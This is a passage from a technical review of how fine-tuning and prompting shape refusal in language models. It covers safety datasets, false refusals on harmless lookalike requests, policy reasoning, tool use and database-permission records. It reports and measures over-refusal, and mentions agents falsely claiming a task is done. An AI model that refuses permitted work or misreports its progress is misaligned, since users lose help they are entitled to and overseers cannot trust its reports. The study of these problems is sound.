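"Rank 1" is less minimal than it sounds, because each adapted matrix gets its own rank-one update. A 48-layer model with three adapted matrices per MLP gets 144 of them. LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning also did not carry over to ordinary instruction-tuned models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation is that LoRA preserves an existing ability best when that ability depends on many directions, as reasoning does. Their main results cover only harmful requests and reasoning tests, so they don't show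 whether the adapters caused false refusals.

The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a small adapter can make a model more willing to refuse. A prompt can in principle do the same, since a prefix can also push hidden states in one direction, so low dimension is no reason to expect prompting to fail.

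## Training on examples of refusals and safe answers

If a rank-1 adapter is enough to make a model refuse more, what the model learns about refusing depends mostly on its training examples. A safety example pairs a request with the reply the developer wants, and the loss weights every token of that reply equally, including the apology and the polite closing.

### What a safety example contains

Most safety replies combine up to three parts. The table shows them for an invented request to explain how to print counterfeit banknotes.

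| Part | Invented text | What the model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | An opening that fits almost any request |
| Reason | "Printing counterfeit money is a serious crime." | A link between this request and a harm |
| Alternative | "If you need notes for a film, a prop company can supply them." | Another way to help the user |

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, built one of the first open datasets of this kind. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies, had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, mostly refusals, and checked them by hand. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 general instructions and used LoRA to train LLaMA and Falcon models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The models had not already been trained as chat assistants, so the training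 added refusals more than it changed existing ones.

Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made the models substantially safer without making them significantly less capable on standard benchmarks. Too many safety examples made the models refuse harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds. The experiments mainly compared different amounts of safety data, so they leave open whether a prompt would have worked as well.

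The same trade-off appears in newer models. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with 1,000 refusals and 20,000 general instructions. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then replied safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

### Why refusals spread to similar requests

Lu and colleagues explain the false refusals by how training on one request affects another. In a simplified form that follows only the score of the refusal token, one training step on a harmful request *x* changes that score for another request *x*′ by about

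η K(*x*′, *x*) (1 − p)

Here η is the learning rate and p is the probability the model already gives to the refusal token after *x*. K is the dot product of two gradients, which measure how the score for each request responds to small changes in the weights. If K is large, teaching the model to refuse *x* also teaches it to refuse *x*′.

Suppose a model computes two features of each request: whether it contains a violent word and whether the user wants to hurt someone. A harmful request has the values (1, 1), and a question about killing a frozen computer program has (1, 0). If the refusal score is a weighted sum of the features, K is the dot product of the two requests' feature values. K is 2 for the harmful request with itself and 1 for the harmful request with the computer question, so a training step on the harmful request that raises its refusal score by 2 also raises the computer question's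 score by 1.

Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary requests. K between the harmful requests and their lookalikes stayed high throughout training, so ordinary refusal training did not by itself teach the model to separate them. Partway through training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability of refusing even an ordinary question about how hurricanes form reached about 10%.

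Their remedy is contrastive training, which pulls the hidden states of similar examples together and pushes those of different kinds apart. Before any refusal training, they separated 500 harmful requests from the 250 harmless ones in XSTest at a middle layer, with the later layers frozen. The loss pushes hardest on the pairs the model separates worst. In the two-feature example, moving the computer question to (1, −1) would reduce K to zero, so refusal training would no longer affect that question. Lu and colleagues proved that separating the hidden states lowers an upper bound on K, under assumptions that include approximately linear behaviour near the trained weights.

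The table shows the share of harmless OR-Bench questions that the models answered. The middle column gives results for models fine-tuned with the same XSTest questions added to the data as ordinary examples.

| Model | Refusal training | With harmless lookalikes added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

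On harmful requests, the share of safe replies rose from 72% to 81% in the smallest model and fell by one or two points in the others. The models therefore became better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Other abilities declined somewhat. Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, fell from 45% to 39%.

The OR-Bench results come from checking responses against a list of refusal phrases, which can miss hedged refusals. Lu and colleagues compared their method with other kinds of training and with steering of hidden states, but not with prompting. A prompt containing a few pairs of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes would have been an obvious alternative.

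### How the refusal statement causes false refusals

K depends on the requests, but the target replies also affect what the model learns. If every safety reply begins with the same apology, each example raises the probability of the same opening tokens, whereas replies that each begin with their own reason spread the increase over many different tokens.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested this by rewriting 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' examples in three versions, with only the refusal statement, only the reason, or both. In the original dataset, 89% of the replies gave a refusal followed by a reason. Kim and Kim mixed each version with 1,024 general instructions and used QLoRA to train four base models with no previous chat training. Safety examples made up 20% of the mixture, far above 3%, which may partly explain the high false refusal rates below.

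They also tested the base models without further training, giving them short general instructions and five worked examples in context. Three of the five were safety examples in one of the same three forms. The table shows false refusals on XSTest, counting evasive and partial answers as refusals.

| Model and method | Statement only | Reason only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 52% | 29% | 61% |
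| Llama-3.1-8B, examples in context | 42% | 19% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 44% | 25% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B, examples in context | 48% | 28% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained | 50% | 32% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B, examples in context | 42% | 19% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 69% | 35% | 63% |

Training on reasons alone gave the fewest false refusals in every model. On two sets of harmful requests, no trained version complied with more than 6%. Llama complied with 2% of one set, MaliciousInstruct, after training on both parts and with 6% after training on reasons alone. Even so, d′ calculated from that set and XSTest rose from 1.77 to 2.11, so the version trained on reasons alone separated harmful from harmless requests better. That estimate is rough because MaliciousInstruct has only 100 requests, and four of them account for the rise in compliance.

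The comparison with worked examples is strong evidence that prompting can match training. Five examples in the prompt produced fewer false refusals than training on 1,280 examples in six of the nine comparisons, and the same number in a seventh. The prompted models complied with at most 7% of harmful requests. Leaving out the refusal statement helped them too, and Llama's d′ rose from 1.93 to 2.43. However, these were base models with no established tendency to refuse, so a finished chat model might be harder to change with a few examples.

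Another prompt, the sentence "Let's think step by step", had much less effect when Kim and Kim put it before each test request to the trained models. Llama's false refusal rates were 53%, 28% and 59% for the three kinds of training, almost the same as before. The prompt is weak because it doesn't mention safety or explain the difference between a harmful request and a lookalike. The result shows that a general cue to reason doesn't undo the effects of the training data, but a prompt about false refusals might.

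Kim and Kim then changed the training replies in other ways to find out why the refusal statement had this effect. These are the results for Llama:

| Safety replies in training | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reason | 61% |
| Reason, then refusal statement | 40% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 56% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then reason | 45% |
| First sentence of the reason only | 26% |
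| Reason that names the requested action | 20% |
| Reason in general terms | 34% |

Repeating the same friendly opening across the safety replies brought back most of the false refusals, even though the opening contained no refusal. Much of the problem therefore comes from the repetition, which lets the model learn a single response to anything that looks risky. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the one-sentence reason was about as long as a refusal statement.

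The models' internal behaviour fits this explanation. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and is zero when one token gets all of it. On harmful requests, the entropy of Llama's first token was 0.04 after training with both parts and 1.11 after training on reasons alone. Kim and Kim also blanked out one word of a request at a time to see which words most affected the first token. After training with both parts, an isolated risky word had the most influence in 61% of the XSTest cases they inspected, compared with none after training on reasons alone.

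A more direct test added the refusal statement only to training replies whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions containing it that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for questions about drugs and killing hardly changed. The effect looks larger for "money", where the share fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when a different word was chosen. With 50 questions for each word, the difference between 36% and 42% is only three questions.

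Some of the improvement may also come from correcting mistakes in the data. For example, one training request asks only what happens if someone microwaves a fork. The original reply declines to give instructions, then describes the sparks and the risk of fire. Removing the false refusal leaves a correct answer.

How many safety examples are "too many" depends partly on what the replies contain. As Kim and Kim increased the number from 256 to 2,048, Llama's false refusals rose from 52% to 84% when the replies contained only refusal statements, but from 29% to 30% when they contained only reasons. A developer who needs more safety examples can therefore limit false refusals by changing the content of the replies.

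### The same rules in different words

*Beyond Creed* (Zhang, 2026) tested four styles of writing the same safety policy on three small chat models. It trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for each model on 130 examples, 100 of them refusals. A teacher model wrote the replies under a system prompt that stated the same core safety rules in one of these styles.

One dataset used a plain list of rules as its prompt. Another used a prompt that made the assistant a believer in an invented religion, with twelve commandments from a saint. A third used the same religious prompt but replaced 20 of the 30 harmless examples with passages in which the assistant described its own nature and beliefs. The last used professional commitments such as "I will not deceive users", without religious language. The table shows refusal rates on 320 HarmBench requests.

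| Model | Before training | Rules | Faith | Faith and self-description | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.8% | 64.1% | 67.8% | 63.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.4% | 61.3% | 62.8% | 63.4% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.9% | 52.8% | 57.5% | 54.1% | 76.9% |

The professional commitments raised refusals by 14.7 to 25.9 percentage points, several times the gain from plain rules. Two repeats of the Llama training with different random seeds gave 75.9% and 75.3%, close to the 74.4% in the table. The largest gains did not require a religious identity. But the replies also differed in directness, length and the kinds of reason they gave, so the experiment can't show which feature of the writing mattered.

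The totals also don't show how the models differed in what they learned to refuse. Of Qwen's 47 additional refusals, 34 were for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Some of the Gemma replies that were counted as copyright refusals only asked the user to supply the passage.

Multiple-choice tests give a model no opportunity to decline a harmless request, so stable scores on MMLU and a science test don't rule out excessive refusal, although Zhang argues that they do. Of the three Llama versions in Kim and Kim's experiment, the one with the most false refusals also had the highest MMLU score. Zhang did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the gains could reflect a greater willingness to refuse in general.

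There was no prompt-only baseline either. Running the untrained models with each of the teacher's existing system prompts would have shown how much of the gain required training.

### A detailed prompt against 7,019 examples

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) compared training with a carefully written prompt. They wanted Qwen3.5-27B to refuse more supportively when a request concerned self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons or violence. A good reply would decline, suggest a step based on an established psychological method, refer the user to outside help and end supportively.

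Their system prompt covered all this, with strategies, helplines and two worked examples for each subject, and included an instruction to treat educational questions normally. They trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter on 7,019 pairs of requests and replies. The replies came from only 14 hand-written sample replies, each used for about 500 requests on average. Another language model added reasoning to connect each request to its reply.

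A judge model scored replies to 500 new requests for refusal, psychological grounding, referral to outside help and relevance. The table also includes SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests in 44 categories, and XSTest. The generic prompt contained only a statement that the model was a helpful assistant.

| Measure | Original model, generic prompt | Original model, detailed prompt | Trained model, generic prompt |
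|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on the 500 requests | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Relevance, from 1 to 5 | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Overall quality, out of 100 | 71.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 |
| Compliance on SORRY-Bench | 13.2% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | 12.4% | 24.0% | 4.8% |
| Refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts | 63.0% | 78.5% | 15.0% |

Training reduced compliance more than the detailed prompt did, both on the 500 requests and on SORRY-Bench, where the prompt made no difference to compliance with plainly worded requests. The prompt produced better replies overall because the model adapted them to the user. The trained model often applied a crisis template to factual questions or mistook a victim for someone planning violence. This may be due less to fine-tuning itself than to the dataset, which contained very few model replies.

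On XSTest, the detailed prompt increased refusals of both safe and unsafe prompts and left d′ almost unchanged, at 1.50 compared with 1.49. Gupta and Tanwisuth found the same pattern for system prompts in general. Training lowered d′ to 0.63. With no system prompt, refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 59.0% before training to 17.0% afterwards.

Barmina and colleagues attribute that fall to training data that covered only five subjects. But SORRY-Bench also covers many other subjects, and the trained model complied with none of its requests. Differences in grading may explain part of the contradiction. The SORRY-Bench judge checks whether a reply fulfils the request, while the XSTest judge checks whether it refuses. A sympathetic reply that offers a helpline could fail to fulfil a request without being graded as a refusal.

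This is the strongest prompt in any of these comparisons, and neither method is better on every measure. A fairer test would be to train the model on varied replies that the same model wrote under the detailed prompt, so that both methods were aimed at the same behaviour.

### Reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, uses training data of roughly that kind. The model starts from a written safety policy, reasons about how it applies to a request and then writes the answer, whereas in Barmina and colleagues' data another model wrote reasoning to fit an existing reply.

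To create the examples, OpenAI puts the relevant policy text in the context together with the request. A judge model that also has the policy scores the reasoning and answers, and OpenAI keeps the better ones. It then removes the policy from the context and fine-tunes the model on the rest:

Generate reasoning and answer from p(reasoning, answer | policy, request).

Train to increase p(reasoning, answer | request).

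To do well on the second line, the model has to reproduce the relevant parts of the policy from its weights. Next, during reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the policy. The judge doesn't see the reasoning at this stage, which reduces the pressure on the model to write reasoning that only looks compliant.

The supervised examples come from a prompted model, so their success doesn't show that prompting couldn't produce the behaviour. Training lets the model behave this way without a long policy in every context, and reinforcement learning can then improve on what the prompt produced. But changing a learned policy takes more training, whereas a developer can edit a policy in a prompt immediately.

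Kim and Kim's results suggest why such examples might reduce false refusals. The tokens that lead to a refusal now depend on the request and the rule that applies to it, instead of being the same apology each time. Kim and Kim's "step by step" prompt gave the model no policy to reason from, so the prompt's failure is only weak evidence against this method.

### From refusals to safe completions

A policy that allows only compliance or refusal works poorly for requests with both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI moved towards safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. These are replies that help as much as the safety policy allows. Training is based on the safety of the reply itself, so the model doesn't have to classify every request as one to answer or refuse.

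In simplified form, the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. Suppose someone asks about dangerous mixtures of household cleaning products. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions with quantities | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Flat refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Warning about which products to keep apart | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

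Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores prevents a very helpful reply from making up for being unsafe. It also gives a flat refusal a low reward when a safe and more useful reply exists. If a request has no safe direct answer, the model can earn a higher reward by explaining why it won't answer directly and offering an alternative. Offering alternatives, often an afterthought in older safety examples, therefore becomes a main part of what the model learns.

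Graders differ on whether a safe partial answer counts as a refusal, so a comparison with prompting would need to score safety and helpfulness separately. It would also need to give the prompted model the same instruction to help within safe limits.

### Whether refusal training carries over to tool use

An agent can do harm through a tool even when it refuses in writing. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied this with seven open-weight chat models and a tool that fetched web pages. The study used 296 requests to open a given page and use it for a harmful task, each paired with a harmless request to summarise the same page. Before any further training, 33.6% of the tool calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn.

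They then trained each model on 80 other harmful requests, each paired with one of eight short written refusals, and on 80 harmless instructions with normal replies. None of the examples involved a tool. The table shows how often each model called the tool.

| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
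| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After training, the first three models made fewer harmful calls but still used the tool for almost all harmless requests. Refusal training in chat can therefore carry over to actions, though many harmful calls remained. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmless calls. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool, and Qwen produced repeated tool-call tokens. Nawal and colleagues used one set of training settings and one random seed for every model, so better settings might have prevented some of these failures.

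They also tested prompts, in a separate experiment with somewhat different starting rates. A safety warning in the system prompt, combined with a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls, reduced harmful calls from 57.4% to 43.2% on average across six models. Two of these models were also trained successfully, and in both, training removed a larger share of the harmful calls than the prompt did (28% versus 20% in Llama-3.1-8B, and 65% versus 45% in Hermes).

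Training did somewhat better than prompting in both models, even though the training examples never mentioned tools and the prompt addressed them directly. But the prompts were fixed warnings without worked examples, and the starting rates differed, so a close comparison is unreliable.

Fewer tool calls don't necessarily mean less harm. Before training, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave a harmful reply to 67.2% of them, mostly without opening the page.

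## Training on permit-or-deny records

People and judge models often disagree about what counts as a refusal and which requests should be refused. Database permissions largely avoid this problem because a written policy specifies whether a user may see the data needed to answer a question, and a program can work out the correct decision. Researchers have therefore used database permissions to test whether training can make a model follow a rule that it breaks when only prompted.

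The training examples are decision records, each containing a situation, the rule that applies and the correct choice. These records contain permissions instead of the payoffs found in some other decision records.

### What a decision record contains

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) trained models on records like this invented one. Its policy and query are written in SQL, the standard language for databases.

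| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Database | Table "patients" with columns id, name, ward, diagnosis |
| Policy | GRANT SELECT (id, name, ward) ON patients TO clerk; GRANT SELECT ON patients TO clinician; |
| User | clerk |
| Question | How many patients on ward 3 have pneumonia? |
| Target | Access Denied |

If the user is a clinician, the target becomes a query: SELECT COUNT(*) FROM patients WHERE ward = 3 AND diagnosis = 'pneumonia'.

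A rule engine, an ordinary program with no language model in it, chooses between the two targets. It starts from the reference query that a person wrote for the question, lists every table and column the query touches, and compares the list with the user's permissions:

permit if needed(query) ⊆ allowed(user), otherwise deny

The query above uses the columns "ward" and "diagnosis". The clerk isn't allowed to read "diagnosis", so the engine denies the request, even though the answer would be a single number. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, label their records in the same way, requiring permission even for columns that a query uses only to filter, sort or join tables.

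The labels are consistent, but they depend on the reference query. If a different query could answer the question from permitted columns alone, the engine would still deny the request. The engine also doesn't check what users can infer from permitted data, so a user who may see hourly wages and hours worked can calculate a salary that the policy hides.

Klisura and colleagues made about half of their training records denials. If 90% were permits, a model that always wrote a query would be right 90% of the time without reading the policy. Permits and denials should also be balanced within each question, because if every question about diagnoses ended in a denial, the model could learn to refuse whenever it saw the word "diagnosis".

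In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) make four records from each question so that the label cannot be predicted from the question alone. Two records give the user a permitted role, either the lowest role with access or the manager of someone in that role. Of the other two, one gives the user a role without access and the other gives a role that does not exist in the organisation.

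The loss is computed only on the target. Suppose "Access Denied" takes three tokens, including the end marker, and a typical SQL query takes 30. In a pair of records with one denial and one query, only two of the 33 target tokens, the first of each reply, determine whether the model permits or denies the request. Most of the others train the model to write SQL. Every denial also uses the same words, and this kind of repetition increased false refusals in Kim and Kim's experiments.

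Because the policy is in the context, these records train the model to follow a particular kind of prompt, which isn't strictly default behaviour.

### A prompt, a checker and an adapter

Klisura and colleagues added permissions to Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions and SQL queries. BIRD has larger databases and longer policies than Spider. Each database has four roles, whose access ranges from the whole database to only a few harmless tables and columns.

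The paper compares three methods. In the first, a prompt gives the model the database layout, the policy, the user and the question, and asks for either a query or a refusal. The second uses two prompts. One model writes a query without seeing the policy, then a checker lists the tables and columns in that query and decides whether the user may run it. The third is a rank-16 LoRA adapter trained on Spider records.

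Their main measure is the F1 score for refusals. Precision P is the share of the model's refusals that were correct, and recall R is the share of forbidden requests that it refused. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose 100 of 200 requests are forbidden, and a model refuses 90, 80 of which are forbidden. Its precision is 0.89, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.84. A model that refused all 200 would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. On a balanced test, a score near 0.667 may therefore mean that a model has learned nothing about permissions.

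| Method | Mistral-7B, Spider | Mistral-7B, BIRD | Llama-3.1-8B, Spider | Llama-3.1-8B, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no examples | 0.599 | 0.552 | 0.713 | 0.633 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 0.327 | 0.467 | 0.724 | 0.647 |
| GPT-4o-mini checks the query | 0.874 | 0.816 | 0.871 | 0.839 |
| Same model checks its own query | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| LoRA, trained on Spider | 0.933 | 0.663 | 0.878 | 0.646 |

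On Spider, LoRA raised Mistral's score from 0.599 to 0.933, compared with 0.874 with the checker. On BIRD, whose databases were not in the adapter's training data, Mistral scored only 0.663 with LoRA and 0.816 with the checker.

The checker in that comparison was GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than Mistral. When Mistral checked its own queries, it refused 96% of forbidden Spider requests, but only half of its refusals were correct. Among the options that use only Mistral, training therefore worked far better than either kind of prompt on Spider, and about as well as self-checking on BIRD. A developer free to choose another model could do better on BIRD by prompting GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.780 with worked examples in a single prompt and 0.852 when it both wrote and checked the queries.

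Mistral's respectable BIRD score after training combines a recall of 0.807 with a precision of only 0.562. If half of the requests were forbidden, as in the training records, these values imply that the model refused 81% of forbidden requests and about 63% of permitted ones. With GPT-4o-mini as checker, the refusal rates were 87% and about 26%.

Training also improved Mistral's SQL. The share of its queries that ran and returned the right result rose from 9% to 76% on Spider and from 8% to 34% on BIRD. Its skill at writing queries carried over to new databases better than its skill at applying permissions did.

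### Familiar databases and long policies

Klisura and colleagues built their records from all of Spider's questions, including its original test set, and held out some questions and some combinations of database and role for the final evaluation. This rules out simple copying of answers. But a combination counts as new even if only the role is new, so the adapter may have trained on the same database under different permissions.

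The reuse favours LoRA on Spider, because the adapter was trained on those databases and the prompted model and checker were not. BIRD removes that advantage. Most methods scored somewhat lower on BIRD, but Mistral's score fell by only about 0.05 with the plain prompt and 0.06 with the checker, compared with 0.27 with LoRA. Most of the adapter's fall is therefore probably due to the unfamiliar databases.

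Policy length explains some of the difficulty of BIRD. Klisura and colleagues sorted its policies into three groups, averaging about 2,700, 8,000 and 22,700 characters. When GPT-4o-mini checked its own queries, its F1 fell from 0.90 on short policies to 0.69 on long ones. When it was given worked examples in a single prompt, its F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.63. The trained Mistral's F1 fell from 0.77 to a reported 0.55, though the precision and recall reported for long policies imply 0.46.

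Long policies hurt every method, and the checker already did better than the adapter on short ones, so policy length doesn't explain why the adapter did worse. But long policies may have put the adapter at a further disadvantage, because training cut every input off at 4,096 tokens. At about four characters per token, a long policy takes more than 5,000 tokens, so the adapter had never trained on a complete one.

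### Refusing more without judging better

Fei and Yang tested performance on new databases more cleanly. They trained Qwen2.5-14B with QLoRA on records from Spider's training questions. They then tested it on Spider's development questions, which use different databases, on BIRD, and on LiveSQLBench, which is harder and modelled on business databases. The rates for permitted requests and the d′ values below are estimates from their results and each dataset's share of permitted requests.

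| Test set | Forbidden requests refused, before and after | Permitted requests refused, before and after | d′, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 26%, 93% | 1%, 38% | 1.7, 1.8 |
| BIRD | 15%, 87% | 0.4%, 35% | 1.7, 1.5 |
| LiveSQLBench | 28%, 89% | 5%, 66% | 1.1, 0.8 |

Training made the model refuse far more often, but it became hardly any better at telling forbidden requests from permitted ones. The estimates of d′ before training are rough because false refusals were rare, but a large improvement would still be visible. Fei and Yang also conclude that the model became biased towards refusal instead of learning to reason about permissions. Gupta and Tanwisuth found the same pattern for system prompts.

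The result also casts doubt on Mistral's 0.933. Training on Spider records caused many false refusals when the Spider databases were new to the model, whereas Klisura and colleagues' adapter made few on databases it may have already seen. Familiarity with the databases is the most likely explanation, but it is not certain because the two experiments also used different models, roles and training settings.

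Some models need no special training for this task. With the policy in the prompt and no examples, GPT-5 broke the policy on 2.6% of all Spider requests and wrongly refused 2.0%. The trained Qwen model broke it on 4.3% and wrongly refused 19.9%. Under the same prompt, the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 broke the policy on 2.1% of requests and the coding version on 33.6%.

Adding worked examples to the prompt was unreliable. Fei and Yang tried two, four and six examples on LiveSQLBench, half of them permits. The examples slightly improved Gemma 3 27B's handling of permissions but made the DeepSeek coding model worse.

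When the prompt listed only the tables and columns the user could read, GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. The model often wrote a query using what was listed when it should have refused.

### Learning one policy by heart

A developer can also leave the policy out of the records, so that training has to encode it in the weights. This changes the model's default behaviour. Almheiri and colleagues did this for an organisation with 20 roles, giving the model only a role and a request. After LoRA training on 6,000 records, Qwen2.5-3B made the right permit-or-deny decision for 89.5% of reworded training requests and 87.5% of new ones. When the model had to write full answers or refusals instead of a verdict, the figures were 80.3% and 72.7%.

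The model therefore applied the learned policy to new requests from the same organisation. The experiment doesn't show that the model could apply another organisation's policy. Nor was the model compared with one that had the policy written out in its prompt.

*LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) reports that Mistral 7B reached 98.5% accuracy after LoRA training on about 1,000 permit-or-deny records. The training and test records came from the same seven fixed policies for submitting, reviewing and grading homework. The program that labelled the test records would have scored 100%, so the result shows only that the model can closely imitate that program.

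### Trusting a claim over the evidence

Permission records give the model one source of truth, the policy. In other decisions, two parts of the context may conflict. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studied such conflicts in decision models, which choose an agent's next step from a list of options without writing any text. These models read the goal, the agent's past actions and the current state of the environment.

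The history can be wrong. An agent may tap a button, note that the task is complete and move on, although the tap did nothing. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built sets of five nearly identical states to find out which source the model follows. Here is one set for the goal of turning on Wi-Fi:

| Agent's history | Current screen | Should the model stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Tapped the Wi-Fi switch | Wi-Fi on | Yes |
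| Tapped the switch and claimed success | Wi-Fi on | Yes |
| No tap | Wi-Fi off | No |
| Tapped the switch | Wi-Fi off | No |
| Tapped the switch and claimed success | Wi-Fi off | No |

The second and last states contain the same claim but need opposite decisions, so only the screen distinguishes them. *CaRT* (2025) uses a similar method to teach models when to stop gathering information, pairing each good stopping point with a slightly altered version in which the model should continue.

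Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made 6,175 such states from phone screens, a text game of household tasks and a simulated online shop. When a failed step came with a false claim of success, a model called decider-4b treated the step as done in 95% of cases on phones, 90% in the household game and 100% in the shop. On phones, adding the tap to the history roughly tripled the probability of stopping, and then adding the claim of success roughly doubled it. Changing the screen to show success instead of failure raised the probability by only about 5%.

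The model's hidden states contained information about whether a step had succeeded. On phone states with a claim of success, a probe of the hidden states separated successful steps from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.74, while the model's own output scored 0.51. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

### Retraining on the five states

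To correct the output, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on the paired states. Let *p* be the probability of the option that treats the step as done, and let *y* be 1 if the step worked and 0 if it failed. The loss is

L = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) + KL(*q*₀ ‖ *q*)

The last term measures how far the model's preferences among the remaining options, *q*, have moved from the original ones, *q*₀, so it penalises changes to anything except the decision to stop. As in ordinary fine-tuning, the examples the model gets most wrong have the largest effect on training. Here, those are failed steps that it confidently treats as done.

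The table shows how often the model still accepted a failed step with a false claim. The tests used phone apps, games and shopping goals kept out of training.

| Training states | Phones | Household tasks | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| 2,755 phone states | 47% | 91% | 100% |
| 1,000 from each domain | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,755 phone states and 1,000 from each other domain | 47% | 0.3% | 0% |

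The phone training worked on new apps. The AUROC of the model's output on phone states with claims rose from 0.50 to 0.84, so the model became much better at distinguishing success from failure, not just more reluctant to stop. Its accuracy on two unrelated tasks barely changed.

But the phone adapter made no real difference in the other two domains. A model that had learned to rely on the evidence over the claim should have improved there too, especially since failures there are easier to spot. In the household game, a failed action always produces the message "Nothing happens." Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that the adapter learned what failure looks like on a phone screen.

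The near-perfect results after training on all three domains need similar caution, because the adapter could have reached 0% by learning a few fixed phrases. In the household game and the shop, a simple classifier based only on the wording of the input also separated success from failure perfectly.

### Taking the history out of the input

If false claims mislead the model, a developer could delete the history from the input, which requires no training. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried this with the original decider-4b. Their results cover failed steps both with and without a false claim, so they aren't directly comparable with the retraining results.

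| Measure | Phones | Household tasks | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed steps accepted, full input | 78% | 59% | 99.7% |
| Failed steps accepted, history removed | 2% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Successful steps rejected, history removed | 93% | 13% | 7.5% |

In the household game and the shop, deleting the history removed most of the errors, with moderate drawbacks. On phones, it made the model almost useless, because the model rejected 93% of correct completions. A single screen often doesn't show which parts of a task the agent has already finished, so the model needs the history even though parts of it may be false.

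A more selective prompt asked the model separately whether the latest step or task had succeeded, and the phone version directed it to the current screen. Compared with using the best threshold on the model's original score, this raised accuracy, averaged over successful and failed steps, from 84% to 97% in the household game. Accuracy hardly changed on phones (from 59% to 60%) and fell in the shop (from 56% to 52%).

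Retraining has the stronger case on phones, where neither change to the input worked. But Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not test worked examples of false claims in the prompt, which would have given the prompted model some of the same information as the adapter. They also tested the retrained model only on stored states, not in a running agent.

### When training teaches a rule

In both the permission and phone experiments, the models learned more than the memorised examples but did not learn a general rule. Mistral applied permissions well to new Spider questions but poorly to BIRD, and decider-4b got better at judging new phone apps but not games or shops. Testing on new examples from the same source can't reveal this limit. The adapter trained on all three domains may have learned one rule or a separate habit for each domain, and only testing it on a fourth domain could show which.

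More varied records may help. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that models trained with a fixed instruction tended to memorise it, and kept following it when the test instruction was different. Varying the instruction during training made them much better at following new versions. For permission records, this suggests varying the form and length of the policy as well as the questions, so that the model can answer reliably only by reading the policy.

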